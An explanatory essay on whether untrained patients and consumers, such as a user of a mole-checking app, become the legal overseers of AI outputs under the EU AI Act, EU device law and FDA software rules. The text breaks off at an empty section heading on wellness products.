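# Lay users as the legal overseers of AI outputs

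## Human oversight, lay users and the kinds of product at issue

Human oversight of an AI system is a person's ability to understand and monitor the system and, where needed, to disregard its output, override it or stop it. Lawmakers often require it for AI products that can do serious harm, reasoning that someone present when the system errs can prevent that harm. The overseer is the natural person who has this task by law, by contract or by default. In a hospital or a bank, the overseer is usually an employee with some relevant training. But many AI products go directly to the public, and the only human present may be a patient or consumer who cannot tell a right output from a wrong one.

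A phone app for checking moles, certified in Europe as a medical device, illustrates the difficulty of relying on lay users for oversight. A man at home photographs a mole on his forearm, and within seconds the app labels it suspicious or harmless. No clinician sees the picture. If the mole is an early melanoma, the deadliest of the common skin cancers, and the app labels it harmless, only the man is in a position to catch the mistake, but he downloaded the app because he could not judge the mole himself.

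Similar products are on the market. SkinVision (2025), a company in Amsterdam, reports more than three million users for its app, which was certified that year in Class IIa, the second lowest of the four risk classes in EU device law. Like every such manufacturer, it supplies instructions for use, which explain a product's purpose, limits and correct use. SkinVision's *Instructions for Use* (2026) describes an over-the-counter app for "laypeople" that indicates risk but does not diagnose. The company advises users with a high-risk result to see a doctor, preferably within four weeks, and users with a low-risk result and no symptoms to set a reminder and check the skin again within three months. The service differs from the simple example in that a panel of dermatologists also reviews pictures that indicate a risk of cancer. SkinVision describes no such check for low-risk results, so the user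 alone has to notice if such a result is wrong.

### The people involved and the errors they can make

A lay user is someone who uses a product without professional training in the field its outputs concern. The term depends on the field, so a dermatologist is not a lay user of the mole app but may well be a lay user of a budgeting chatbot. The European Medical Device Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2017) has a similar category, the "lay person", meaning an individual without formal education in a relevant field of healthcare. Under the regulation, the "user" of a device may be a lay person or a professional. The same kind of app can serve both. *Position statement of the EADV Artificial Intelligence (AI) Task Force* (Sangers, 2023) counts consumers with limited medical knowledge among the users of skin apps, as well as primary care professionals who are not dermatologists. A family doctor who doubts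 a label can examine the mole and knows what else to ask, while a worried man at home has only the label to go on.

Two further terms come from the EU AI Act, the Union's general law on artificial intelligence. A provider is anyone who develops an AI system or has one developed, and who markets it or puts it into service under their own name. A deployer is a person or body using an AI system under its authority, but the definition in the European Commission's *Article 3* excludes use "in the course of a personal non-professional activity". For a medical device, the provider is the manufacturer, according to official EU guidance of June 2025 as reported by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The guidance also cautions that the Act's "deployer" does not mean the "user" of device law.

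The man with the mole is therefore a user and not a deployer, and his situation differs from that of a patient in a clinic. Another skin-cancer AI, DERM, returns a suspected diagnosis, and Skin Analytics supplies it to healthcare organisations (Skin Analytics, *DERM Instructions for Use*, 2026). A clinic that runs DERM is a deployer and can put a trained member of staff in charge of oversight. A home user has no deployer between him and the manufacturer. Writers on the governance of medical AI have mostly had the clinic in mind. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026), in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, expect clinicians increasingly to become supervisors of AI, and observe that patients have received less attention and in many deployments remain passive recipients of its recommendations. The user of a home app has a more active role, since he takes the photograph, reads the result and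 decides what happens next.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on the output of an automated system. It can lead to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, the overseer acts on a wrong output. For example, the app labels a harmless mole suspicious, and the man takes a morning off work to see a doctor and perhaps has a biopsy. In an error of omission, the overseer fails to act because the system gave no warning. For example, the app labels a melanoma harmless, and the man doesn't make the appointment he had half intended to make. "Omission" is the better name for this second mistake because the harm comes from the missing warning, even though "harmless" is itself an output and the man arguably acts on it by staying at home.

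Not every such mistake is evidence of automation bias. A person with no better information than the label may rely on it to a reasonable degree and still come to harm.

False alarms are also easier to discover than missed cancers. A doctor who examines a wrongly flagged mole can correct the error in a single visit, but a missed melanoma may give no sign until it has grown. NICE, the English body that assesses health technologies, reports in *Regulatory information* that the UK device regulator thought three skin products should move from the lowest risk class to Class IIa because a missed diagnosis poses a moderate risk to the person. One of the three was an earlier version of SkinVision.

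### Judging, acting and stopping

Oversight covers three tasks: judging whether an output is correct, deciding whether to act on it, and being able to stop using the system. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's provision on oversight, includes abilities of all three kinds, from interpreting an output correctly to using a "stop" button. A user of the mole app may be able to do some of these tasks but not others.

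The man can stop using the app at any time by deleting it, and he loses only future checks. But deleting it does nothing about a melanoma that the app has already classified as harmless.

He can also decide whether to act. He may see a doctor after a "harmless" label, or ignore a "suspicious" one. Either choice is an override, a decision by the overseer that departs from the system's output. Ignoring a "suspicious" label is the riskier override because it may be fatal, whereas overriding "harmless" only requires an appointment. SkinVision encourages the cautious override by advising users with any doubts about a result to consult a medical professional.

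The user fails at judging the result, because he would need a trained eye to know whether "harmless" is true of this particular mole. Even a dermatologist often wants a biopsy to be sure. SkinVision publishes figures for the app's average accuracy and warns that it may occasionally miss a high-risk spot, but he cannot tell from an average whether tonight's result is one of the misses.

The user has some evidence of his own, because he knows whether the mole has bled, itched or changed since the summer. SkinVision asks about such symptoms after each photograph, but its algorithm does not analyse changes between photographs, so his memory adds information that the picture lacks. He may also notice that several photographs of the same spot, taken in quick succession, get different risk ratings. The company advises users to be cautious in that case and see a professional. Symptoms and inconsistent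 ratings are good reasons for suspicion, but they do not show him which rating is right. He would have neither clue if an early melanoma caused no symptoms and was consistently rated "low risk".

Even if a user remains free to see a doctor, he needs at least some ability to judge the app's labels for his oversight to be better than chance. Suppose he overrides one "harmless" label in ten with no idea which are wrong. On average he will catch a tenth of the missed cancers, and he will also take a tenth of the truly harmless moles to the doctor. Overriding more often raises both shares equally. If he takes every mole to the doctor, he is as safe as the doctor can make him, but the app has contributed nothing. His oversight is better than chance only if he is more likely to override a wrong label than a right one.

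Some manufacturers openly leave the judgment to the user. In the manual for another skin app with a European conformity mark, Skinive (2025) explains that the algorithm compares a photograph with reference cases and offers the three options with the highest percentage of similarity. The user then clicks on the most suitable one. The company advises professionals to rely on their medical expertise and lay users to consult a healthcare professional about all medical concerns, but lay users still have to choose among the three options. It also advises users to repeat the test after 24 hours if the app returns an "unexpected result", which assumes that they had a sound idea of what to expect.

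### Three ways of becoming the overseer

A statute or a regulator's rule can make a lay person an overseer. Partly automated cars are the clearest case, because traffic law in most countries keeps the person at the wheel responsible for watching the road while the software steers. Medical device law does this less directly. Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2017) requires a product for lay use to include, where appropriate, a procedure by which the lay person can verify that it will perform as the manufacturer intended. Such a procedure checks how the device is working. SkinVision's app, for instance, displays green ticks when a picture is in focus, detected and clear, but a picture that passes all of these checks can still get the wrong label.

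The EU AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems, which are subject to its main safety duties. It does not explicitly name patients or consumers as the overseers, and whether it leaves them in that role is disputed.

Instructions and contract terms can also make lay users the overseers of AI outputs. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, state that users of the chatbot ChatGPT "must evaluate Output for accuracy" and accept that they use outputs at their sole risk. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users of agentic features, which carry out tasks such as purchases on the user's behalf, are "responsible for providing oversight appropriate to the task", including setting limits and reviewing what the software does.

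Under a separate clause in the same document, users of ChatGPT for Healthcare should verify its information and exercise "independent professional judgment" about the patient. Lay users have no professional judgment to exercise, yet they must still evaluate the output. OpenAI also states that its services are not intended for the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition, so a man who asks the chatbot about his mole in the hope of a diagnosis is using it outside its stated purpose. Skinive similarly disclaims responsibility for medical decisions based on its app's analysis. How far a court would uphold such terms is a separate question.

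Finally, a person can become the overseer by default because nobody else is there, even if no one assigned them the task and they never accepted it. The law firm Taylor Wessing points out in *When is a medical device including AI subject to the AI Act?* that EU device law exists for the benefit of the user, who may be a patient, and places no obligations on that user. On this account, the man with the mole has no duty of oversight, though he is still the only person who could notice if the label is wrong.

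These routes overlap in practice. European law requires manufacturers of devices for lay use to state in the instructions when the user should consult a healthcare professional. Users still have to recognise when those circumstances arise, and those who never read the instructions are overseers by default.

### The range of products

Skin apps are one of many kinds of product at issue, and these products differ a good deal in how much a lay person can check. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) observe in *Hidden Hazards of Smart Device Medical Advice* that most medical apps sold directly to consumers flag symptoms that may need a professional's attention. Their example is the Apple Watch, which periodically checks the wearer's pulse for irregular rhythms associated with atrial fibrillation, a disorder that can cause strokes. Many people with the disorder feel nothing, so a wearer often cannot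 tell by feel whether a notification, or the lack of one, is correct. A glucose sensor, which people with diabetes wear on the skin to follow their blood sugar, is easier to check, because the wearer can prick a finger and compare the reading with a blood test. Health chatbots answer questions on almost any condition in fluent prose, and a wrong sentence may appear between two correct ones with nothing to distinguish it. In a partly automated car, the lay user is in some ways better placed than the man with the mole, because a driver who knows nothing about how the software works can still see the car drifting out of its lane. But the driver may have stopped paying attention after an hour of uneventful motorway, and may not have time to make a correction that is needed within seconds.

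## How European law can leave a patient or consumer as the overseer

The EU AI Act can leave a lay person as the overseer of a medical AI system without naming them in that role. It divides human oversight between the provider, who designs the system so that people can oversee it, and the deployer, who chooses those people. When a man uses the mole app at home, there is a provider but no deployer. Lawyers can read this gap in at least three ways, and no court has settled the matter. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies these rules to medical devices only from 2 August 2028.

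### Why the mole app is a high-risk system

Human oversight is compulsory only for high-risk systems, so the analysis starts with the app's classification. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* first considers whether the software is an AI system as the Act defines it and what purpose the provider has specified for it. The app clearly is an AI system, because it infers a risk label from a photograph. Its purpose is also clear, because the manufacturer sells it to people who want to check their skin for cancer.

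Article 6(1), in the European Commission's *Article 6*, sets two conditions for AI in regulated products. The AI must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I to the Act, and that product must need a third-party assessment before it goes on sale. The Medical Device Regulation is one of the listed laws. Under it, the third party is a notified body, an independent organisation officially authorised to check products against the regulation.

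Whether a medical device needs a notified body depends on its risk class. *MDCG 2025-6* (June 2025), the European Commission's guidance on how the two laws fit together, has a table matching device classes to high-risk status. Devices in Class IIa and above need a notified body, so the mole app meets both conditions. Most devices in Class I, the lowest class, do not need one, and AI in them is not high-risk under Article 6(1). The device class determines the status under the AI Act, but that status never moves a device into a higher class.

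A skin app that stays in Class I is therefore not subject to the duty of human oversight or to review by a notified body. The UK regulator took the view that three skin products belonged in Class IIa rather than Class I. In the EU, such a reclassification would also bring the AI Act's duties. According to the table, devices that a hospital makes for its own use also fall outside the high-risk category.

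General chatbots will often fall outside Article 6(1) too. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If OpenAI's statement that its services are not intended for diagnosis is decisive, a man who shows ChatGPT a photograph of his mole is not using a medical device. Article 6(1) then does not make the chatbot high-risk, even though he may get much the same answer as from the app. But because sales material also counts, a company that advertised a chatbot as a mole checker could hardly rely on a disclaimer in its terms.

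Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), human involvement does not remove high-risk status, so the mole app keeps that status even if it only informs the man and he makes the decision himself. For medical devices, the same conclusion follows from Article 6(1), since neither of its conditions concerns what a person does with the output. Article 6(3) exempts some systems, such as those that only improve the result of a completed human activity, but only for the uses listed in Annex III, such as education and employment.

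### What the manufacturer has to provide

Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that natural persons can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's consolidated text, this oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular those that persist after the Act's other requirements are applied. For the mole app, the main remaining risk is that it labels a melanoma harmless. Better training data will make such errors rarer, but some will remain.

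Article 14(3) allows the provider to build oversight measures into the system before sale, where technically feasible, to identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or to do both. In a clinic, a built-in measure might be a screen that shows the dermatologist how confident the software is in its label. A measure for the deployer might be a rule that a nurse re-examines every tenth mole with a low-risk result. At home there is nobody to carry out such a rule. The measures must also suit the context of use, so there is reason to expect more built-in protection in an app that people use alone.

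Article 14(4) describes what these measures should achieve. The provider must supply the system to the deployer in such a way that the people with the task of oversight can do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
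- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The man at home can learn about automation bias from a single warning screen, and he can already override or stop the app, but he cannot judge its labels. He would also struggle to monitor it for anomalies, because that usually takes many cases. A clinic that sees hundreds of results a month may notice that an update has made the software miss more cancers. A man who checks three moles a year would see too few results to notice such a pattern, even if he were a dermatologist.

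It is unclear how much of this a manufacturer must achieve for a lay person, since the qualifier "appropriate and proportionate" can justify doing much less. Compliance is also hard to test. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, with empirical tests, which take a lot of resources because people oversee AI in such diverse contexts. For the mole app, a checklist might record that the instructions mention missed cancers. The app could easily pass that checklist and still fail an empirical test, which would show lay people a set of photographs, some with wrong labels, and count how many of the errors they caught.

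### Where the chain breaks

Article 14 requires competent overseers only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. At least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must normally confirm the identification before the deployer acts on it. For all other high-risk systems, the requirement is in Article 26(2), under which deployers must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

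Under the two articles, the manufacturer of a system such as DERM must make oversight possible, and the clinic that runs it must assign that oversight to someone qualified. The clinic must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system's operation and keep its logs for at least six months. If the clinic controls the input data, it must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, the clinic must stop using the system and alert the manufacturer and the authorities.

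None of this applies to the man at home, because Article 3(4) excludes him from the definition of a deployer. Article 2(10) also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from a deployer's obligations (the text appears in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The man therefore has no duty to find himself a competent overseer. The manufacturer has no duty to find him one either, because Article 26(2) binds only deployers.

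Suppose the app labels a melanoma harmless and a dermatologist finds the cancer four months later. Serious harm to a person's health counts as a "serious incident" under the Act. If a clinic had run the app, it would have to report the incident immediately after identifying it, and it would still have any logs under its control. When the app is used at home, the manufacturer must still monitor its product after sale, but it may never hear of the incident, because the man has no duty under the Act to complain and the dermatologist, who did not use the app, is not a deployer.

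The exclusion depends on the activity, not on what the person knows. A beautician with no medical training who checks clients' moles with the app is acting professionally, so they are a deployer and must provide a competent overseer, which they may well be unable to do. If the same beautician uses the app to check a mole on their own arm, nobody has to provide one.

Other provisions also leave out the home user. The European Commission's text of Article 3 defines "instructions for use" as information the provider gives to inform the deployer. The Act's duty to support AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way, covers providers' and deployers' staff and others who operate AI on their behalf. This leaves out patients, who do not use an app on its manufacturer's behalf. The European Union's 2026 amendments also clarified that the duty does not guarantee any individual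 a specific level of literacy.

The manufacturer's duties apply even when there is no deployer. They apply once the manufacturer places a system on the Union market, which it can do by supplying the product commercially for distribution or use, so a sale to a consumer is enough. The app must therefore allow natural persons to oversee it effectively, though it is unclear who those persons are.

### Patients as users of medical devices

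Device law does count the man with the mole as a "user", and the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to consider users' knowledge when they reduce the risk of errors in use. The regulation thus treats lay users as people for whom a product must be safe, rather than as people who supervise it.

This "user" cannot substitute for the missing deployer, because MDCG 2025-6 distinguishes between the two concepts. A dermatologist with a private practice is both a user and a deployer, but if the dermatologist works for a hospital, the hospital is the deployer.

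The guidance is least helpful on the point that matters most for the man at home, because its answers on human oversight do not mention devices that patients use alone. One answer calls for clear oversight mechanisms and instructions that allow "appropriate supervision by healthcare professionals and institutions". The next uses the example of a surgical robot that a healthcare professional oversees. Elsewhere, the document says that patients should receive information about updates and about a system's limitations. The drafters may simply have had other examples in mind. The document is also not binding. Two bodies of national representatives, the AI Board and the Medical Device Coordination Group, endorsed it, and a notice on its first page states that it does not reflect the Commission's official position.

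In *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union* (Medical Law Review, 2024), Solaiman and Malik argue that the Act's risk-based approach fails to protect the patient, as the end user, before harm occurs, and that liability law comes too late. They warn that control over care could pass from doctors and patients to private companies. They also discuss the concern that health technology makes patients responsible for too much of their own care and encourages them to diagnose and medicate themselves.

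The criticism fits the mole app better than many of the cases in the article, which is mostly about AI in the relationship between doctors and patients. Solaiman and Malik write that existing uses of medical AI, including remote tracking through smartwatches, require a healthcare professional to oversee them and make the final decision. The man at home has no such professional. The Act still gives patients some protection before harm occurs, because the manufacturer's duties on data, accuracy and design exist partly for their benefit. But no one has a duty to provide a competent overseer for patients using an app at home.

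### The lay user as the Article 14 overseer

On one reading, the home user is the overseer whom the manufacturer must enable under Article 14. The article refers only to "natural persons" and, outside biometric identification, does not require them to have any qualifications. They must be able to oversee the system while it is in use, when only the user is present at home. Article 14(4) covers people to whom oversight "is assigned" but does not specify who assigns it, so perhaps a manufacturer could do so in its instructions. Article 2(10) offers some further support because it refers to people who use AI for personal purposes as deployers and then exempts them from a deployer's obligations, which would be unnecessary if they were not deployers.

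There are strong objections to this reading. The definition in Article 3(4) is explicit, and the drafters may have included the exemption in Article 2(10) only as a precaution. Article 14(4) requires the provider to supply the system "to the deployer", and Article 26(2), the only provision that requires anyone to assign oversight, also requires the overseer to be competent. Under Recital 73 in the Act's explanatory preamble, as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, oversight measures should guarantee, where appropriate, that overseers have the necessary competence. Making a lay person the overseer by default fits poorly with that aim. It would also be odd for patients to have a trained overseer in a clinic, where a doctor is nearby anyway, but an untrained one at home.

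If this reading is right, the manufacturer would have to enable a lay person to interpret the app's labels correctly and to notice when something is wrong, but the reading would not give the man a legal duty to oversee anything. If a regulator took the manufacturer's duty literally, the mole app might be unable to meet it, which could keep products like it off the market. A regulator that relied on the words "appropriate and proportionate" might require little more than a warning and advice to see a doctor, in which case the reading could change almost nothing.

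Some people may welcome the lenient version because it lets adults make their own decisions about their health. Solaiman and Malik quote the UK Supreme Court's description of patients as adults who can understand that treatment is uncertain and accept responsibility for risks. However, the court was describing patients in the care of doctors. Respect for autonomy is a good reason to let the man use the app, but it does not show that he can tell when the label is wrong.

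### Built-in measures on their own

A manufacturer could instead argue that it can satisfy Article 14 entirely through design. Article 14(3) permits "either one or both" types of measure, so the provider need not leave anything to a deployer. The mole app could refuse to label a blurred photograph, withhold a low-risk result when the software is uncertain, or advise a visit to the doctor whenever the user reports bleeding. MDCG 2025-6 gives this argument some support because it describes human oversight as a possible risk management measure within the usual order of priority for devices. Under that order, manufacturers first make the design safe, then add protections such as alarms, and finally provide information about the remaining risks. According to the guidance, the design of a highly autonomous surgical system should not allow human intervention in the critical parts of an operation.

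The argument's weakness is that Article 14(3) concerns the means of oversight, while Article 14(1) still requires that natural persons be able to oversee the system. A stop button is a built-in measure, but someone has to press it. The refusal to label a blurred photograph involves no human judgment and fits more naturally under the Act's separate accuracy requirement. If every safety feature counted as human oversight, Article 14 would add little to the rest of the Act, although its stated purpose is to address risks that remain despite the other requirements.

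Some built-in measures do involve a person. If the app advises the user to see a doctor whenever he reports bleeding, it relies on information that only he has, and he decides whether to follow the advice. The lay user is then again the overseer, but with a narrower task that he may be able to perform. The app could instead send uncertain pictures to a dermatologist employed by the manufacturer. A qualified person would then oversee those results, but not the wrong results that the software had rated as certain. The argument from design therefore works best for products that give the user a task within his abilities or involve an expert.

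### A hospital or another body as the deployer

The third possible reading is that there is a deployer after all. Suppose a hospital gives its patients the mole app after an operation for skin cancer, receives the results and uses them to decide whom to call in. The hospital is using the system under its authority and for professional purposes, even though the patients hold the phones. It would then have to appoint a competent person under Article 26(2) and monitor the system. Of the three readings, this one follows the wording of the Act most closely and gives patients the most protection.

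The argument that an organisation supplying the app is its deployer becomes less convincing as the organisation's involvement decreases. If a health insurer pays for subscriptions but never sees a result, it is doubtful that it "uses" the app. An app store has an even weaker connection. It makes the product available, which the Act calls distribution, and a distributor is not a deployer just because customers use what it supplies. A hospital that merely recommends the app in a leaflet is probably not a deployer either. An organisation that wants to avoid a deployer's duties thus has a reason not to look at the results, although patients would be safer if it did.

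The manufacturer itself might also count as a deployer. If the app sends each photograph to the manufacturer's servers, the company arguably uses the AI there, under its own authority, to provide a service. The Act does not prevent one company from having both roles, and the European Union's 2026 amendments refer to providers and deployers within the same undertaking. On this view the manufacturer would have to appoint a competent overseer for its home users. But this reading may be too broad, because it would make nearly every company that runs AI online for consumers a deployer. It would also make the manufacturer's status depend on something that makes no difference to the man with the mole, namely whether the software runs on a server or on his phone.

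For an app that a consumer buys directly, the most defensible position combines parts of the first two readings. The manufacturer must build in measures that suit the product's actual users, who at home are usually lay people. This gives authorities grounds to demand more than a warning, but the home user still lacks the competent overseer that Article 26(2) would require in a clinic.

### The 2026 amendments and the guidance still to come

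The Parliament and the Council signed the final text of the Digital Omnibus on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, three days after publication in the Official Journal. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027 for AI in products covered by Annex I, including medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. EU legislators justified the delay partly by the late arrival of technical standards and national enforcement authorities.

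Medical devices remain in Section A of Annex I, where the high-risk rules apply directly. Only machinery moved to Section B, where most of the Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the machinery law.

The amendments could still weaken Article 14 for medical devices. A new Article 2(13) allows limits on certain requirements, including those on human oversight, where a product law such as the Medical Device Regulation already provides equivalent or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers. A manufacturer of a home app could argue that the device rules on lay users already provide equivalent protection. But according to MDCG 2025-6, device law does not explicitly address the risks specific to AI, which would weaken that argument. The Commission cannot limit Article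 26 under this provision, but that does not help a patient who has no deployer.

Under the revised Article 111(2), a system already on the market before the rules apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly after that date. A mole app certified in 2025 could remain on sale after August 2028 without meeting Article 14, as long as its design did not change significantly. Software changes often, so the exemption may not last long for any one app. That depends largely on whether authorities treat retraining an algorithm as a significant change.

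There is still no official guidance on who should oversee a home device. The European Commission was due to issue its classification guidelines by 2 February 2026 but did not publish a draft until May. The Commission's page *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final text by the end of the year, but no final version seems to have appeared by early December. The final text is unlikely to settle who should oversee a home device, because the draft covers only whether a system is high-risk and not how to comply with the requirements that follow (datalawgy, *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*).

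Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*, based on the Act as it stood in June 2024. At EU level, the 2026 amendments confirm that the Commission is to issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15 and extend that task to the deployer's duties in Article 26. They set no deadline for these guidelines. Separate guidelines are due by 1 August 2027 on how manufacturers can combine the AI Act's requirements with those of product laws such as the Medical Device Regulation.

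## How United States law asks whether a patient can check software

In the United States, the question of who can check an AI output arises when the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether software is a medical device, which is earlier than it arises under the EU AI Act. Some software that advises doctors is exempt from device regulation if the doctor can review the reasons for its advice. This exemption does not cover software that advises patients. The manufacturer of such software may have to prove to the FDA that it works and that ordinary people can use it.

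### The exemption for software that a professional can review

Congress created the exemption in December 2016, when it added section 520(o) to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a webinar for FDA, explains that the section removes five kinds of software from the definition of a device. Section 520(o)(1)(E) covers clinical decision support, software that helps someone decide about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease. The other four exclusions cover software for hospital administration, healthy lifestyles, patient records, and the storage or display of data.

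Decision-support software is exempt only if it meets all four statutory criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets one by one:

1. Its purpose is not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
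3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

FDA published this nonbinding guidance on 6 January 2026, replacing a 2022 version, and reissued it on 29 January with a minor correction. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, find it unusual that FDA made such changes to the 2022 version without seeking public comment. They add that FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to promote AI innovation, although the text hardly mentions AI.

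FDA reads the rule on images and signals broadly. Dermatology pictures count as medical images, and so does a picture taken for another reason if software later analyses it for a medical purpose, such as a holiday snapshot that an app uses to examine a mole. A "pattern" means repeated measurements, such as readings from a glucose sensor. A single glucose result from a laboratory is ordinary medical information, which exempt software may use.

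The professional must hold a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care. The software may give the professional a list of options, even a ranked one, but it may not replace or direct their judgment. A tool that names one specific diagnosis or treatment fails this criterion. FDA said in January 2026, however, that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against such a tool if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria. One of its examples is software that sorts patients with chronic low back pain into conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon, with a professional reviewing the result.

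Independent review depends mainly on what the manufacturer discloses. FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, what data the algorithm relies on, and how well it performed in clinical studies. The output should also alert the professional to missing or unexpected patient data. In one of FDA's examples, software trained on 100,000 cases suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. It is still a device, because the doctor cannot find out which variables influenced the suggestion or whether the results apply to their patients.

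This test concerns what the software lets users do, so a manufacturer can meet it even if busy doctors never open the explanation. However, FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests to show that their approach works.

### Why software for patients does not qualify

Under FDA's interpretation, software that supports or gives recommendations to patients or caregivers is a device. The back-pain tool would no longer qualify for the exemption if its manufacturer sold it to patients, even with the same inputs and on-screen explanation.

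FDA gives the example of software that helps a person with diabetes calculate an insulin dose from their food, pre-meal blood sugar and expected exercise. The software is a device because its user is not a health professional and the decision is urgent, even though it uses no image or sensor stream and many people with diabetes could check the arithmetic by hand.

A licence is a crude measure of who can check an output. FDA's list of professionals includes dentists, clinical social workers and speech-language pathologists, few of whom could assess advice on chemotherapy. FDA partly corrects for this in its examples of exempt software, where the intended professional has enough time and training to understand the guidelines or studies behind a recommendation. It makes no similar allowance for expert patients, although someone who has had diabetes for thirty years may know more about insulin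 doses than many of the listed professionals. However, a rule based on licences is easier to apply, and a manufacturer cannot know which of its customers are experts.

FDA does not review every device before sale. For patient software, the 2026 guidance refers manufacturers to older policies, including FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022). Under such policies, FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules for some functions it considers low-risk. So although the exemption in section 520(o)(1)(E) does not cover software for patients, FDA can still decide not to enforce those rules for a particular product.

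### Automation bias in the 2026 guidance

The FDA warns that automation bias can lead to errors of commission and omission, and that the bias increases in urgent situations because the user has too little time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the independent-review criterion, however well the manufacturer explains the software. One example is an alarm that warns a nurse of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

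In the 2022 version, FDA also considered automation and time pressure when it asked whether software merely supports a professional's judgment. FDA has since removed that discussion, but Faruq and Deoras confirm that it still considers both factors when it applies the independent-review criterion. The removal therefore probably lets less software escape regulation than *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, a summary on JD Supra, suggests.

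FDA discusses automation bias only for professionals, since software for patients is outside the exemption. Its reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to lay users. A doctor with enough time can compare a recommendation with the guidelines and the patient's history, but the man with the mole has nothing to compare the label with, however long he takes.

### Evidence, labels and usability tests

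For devices sold over the counter, FDA relies on evidence about the product and about how lay people use it, as in its rules for heart-rhythm software. On 9 August 2018, Apple asked FDA to classify the Apple Watch's pulse check, the Irregular Rhythm Notification Feature. A new type of device automatically falls into Class III, which requires premarket approval. FDA can move it down to Class II if "special controls", or requirements written for that type of device, provide reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. FDA moved Apple's feature to Class II after 33 days. Later products of the same type must meet the same controls, and they can use a less burdensome route if they are substantially equivalent to Apple's feature.

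The order that added these controls to the federal regulations, FDA's *Classification of the Photoplethysmograph Analysis Software for Over-the-Counter Use* (2022), matches each risk with measures to reduce it. (A photoplethysmograph measures the pulse with light.)

| Risk | Measures that FDA requires |
|---|---|
| A poor signal leads to a missed irregular rhythm | Clinical testing, usability testing, labelling |
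| The user misinterprets the output or relies on it too much | Usability testing, labelling |
| The software misses an irregular rhythm | Clinical testing, software checks, non-clinical testing, labelling |
| The software raises a false alarm | Clinical testing, software checks, non-clinical testing, labelling |

FDA expects the manufacturer to make missed rhythms and false alarms rare and to describe the software's limits on the label. The measures against these errors do not include usability testing, and FDA does not rely on the wearer to catch the errors that remain.

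Section 870.2790 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Photoplethysmograph analysis software for over-the-counter use*, covers the pulse software. Section 870.2345, *Electrocardiograph software for over-the-counter use*, covers software that records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. FDA created the ECG section in response to a request described in *De Novo Classification Request for ECG App*. Both sections were still in the eCFR, the government's online edition of the Code, in July 2026.

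The two rules have the same usability requirements. Testing must show that users can operate the device correctly after reading only its labelling, interpret the output correctly, and understand when to seek medical care. Neither rule requires users to be able to verify the output.

Suppose a tester shows a volunteer an alert about an irregular heart rhythm and asks what it means. The volunteer answers that their heartbeat may be irregular and that they should talk to a doctor. That answer correctly explains the alert whether the alert is true or false. To find out whether people can verify alerts, the tester would have to mix true and false alerts and ask volunteers to tell them apart. The rules do not require such a test, and most people would probably fail it.

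The label must summarise the manufacturer's clinical tests. For ECG software, these must report sensitivity, the share of real cases that the software detects. They must also report either specificity, the share of healthy cases that it correctly clears, or positive predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct. As with SkinVision's accuracy figures, a wearer cannot tell from these averages whether a particular alert is wrong. The software may also perform differently in everyday use than in the tests.

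The wearer keeps one task that resembles oversight, which is to get help when they feel faint, even if the watch has raised no alarm. FDA lists failing to seek treatment despite acute symptoms, such as a fluttering sensation in the chest or lightheadedness, among the harms of over-reliance. Lay people can manage this override because it depends on what they feel, not on whether they can read a heart trace.

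FDA also proposed more detailed expectations for AI in draft guidance in 2025. According to *From Bench to Bedside* (Solaiman, 2025), the guidance covers what manufacturers of AI devices should submit before sale, including evidence of performance, and monitoring for changes in the data afterwards. Solaiman also criticises approval systems such as FDA's for leaving out some devices, which then reach the market without adequate checks.

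### Wellness products

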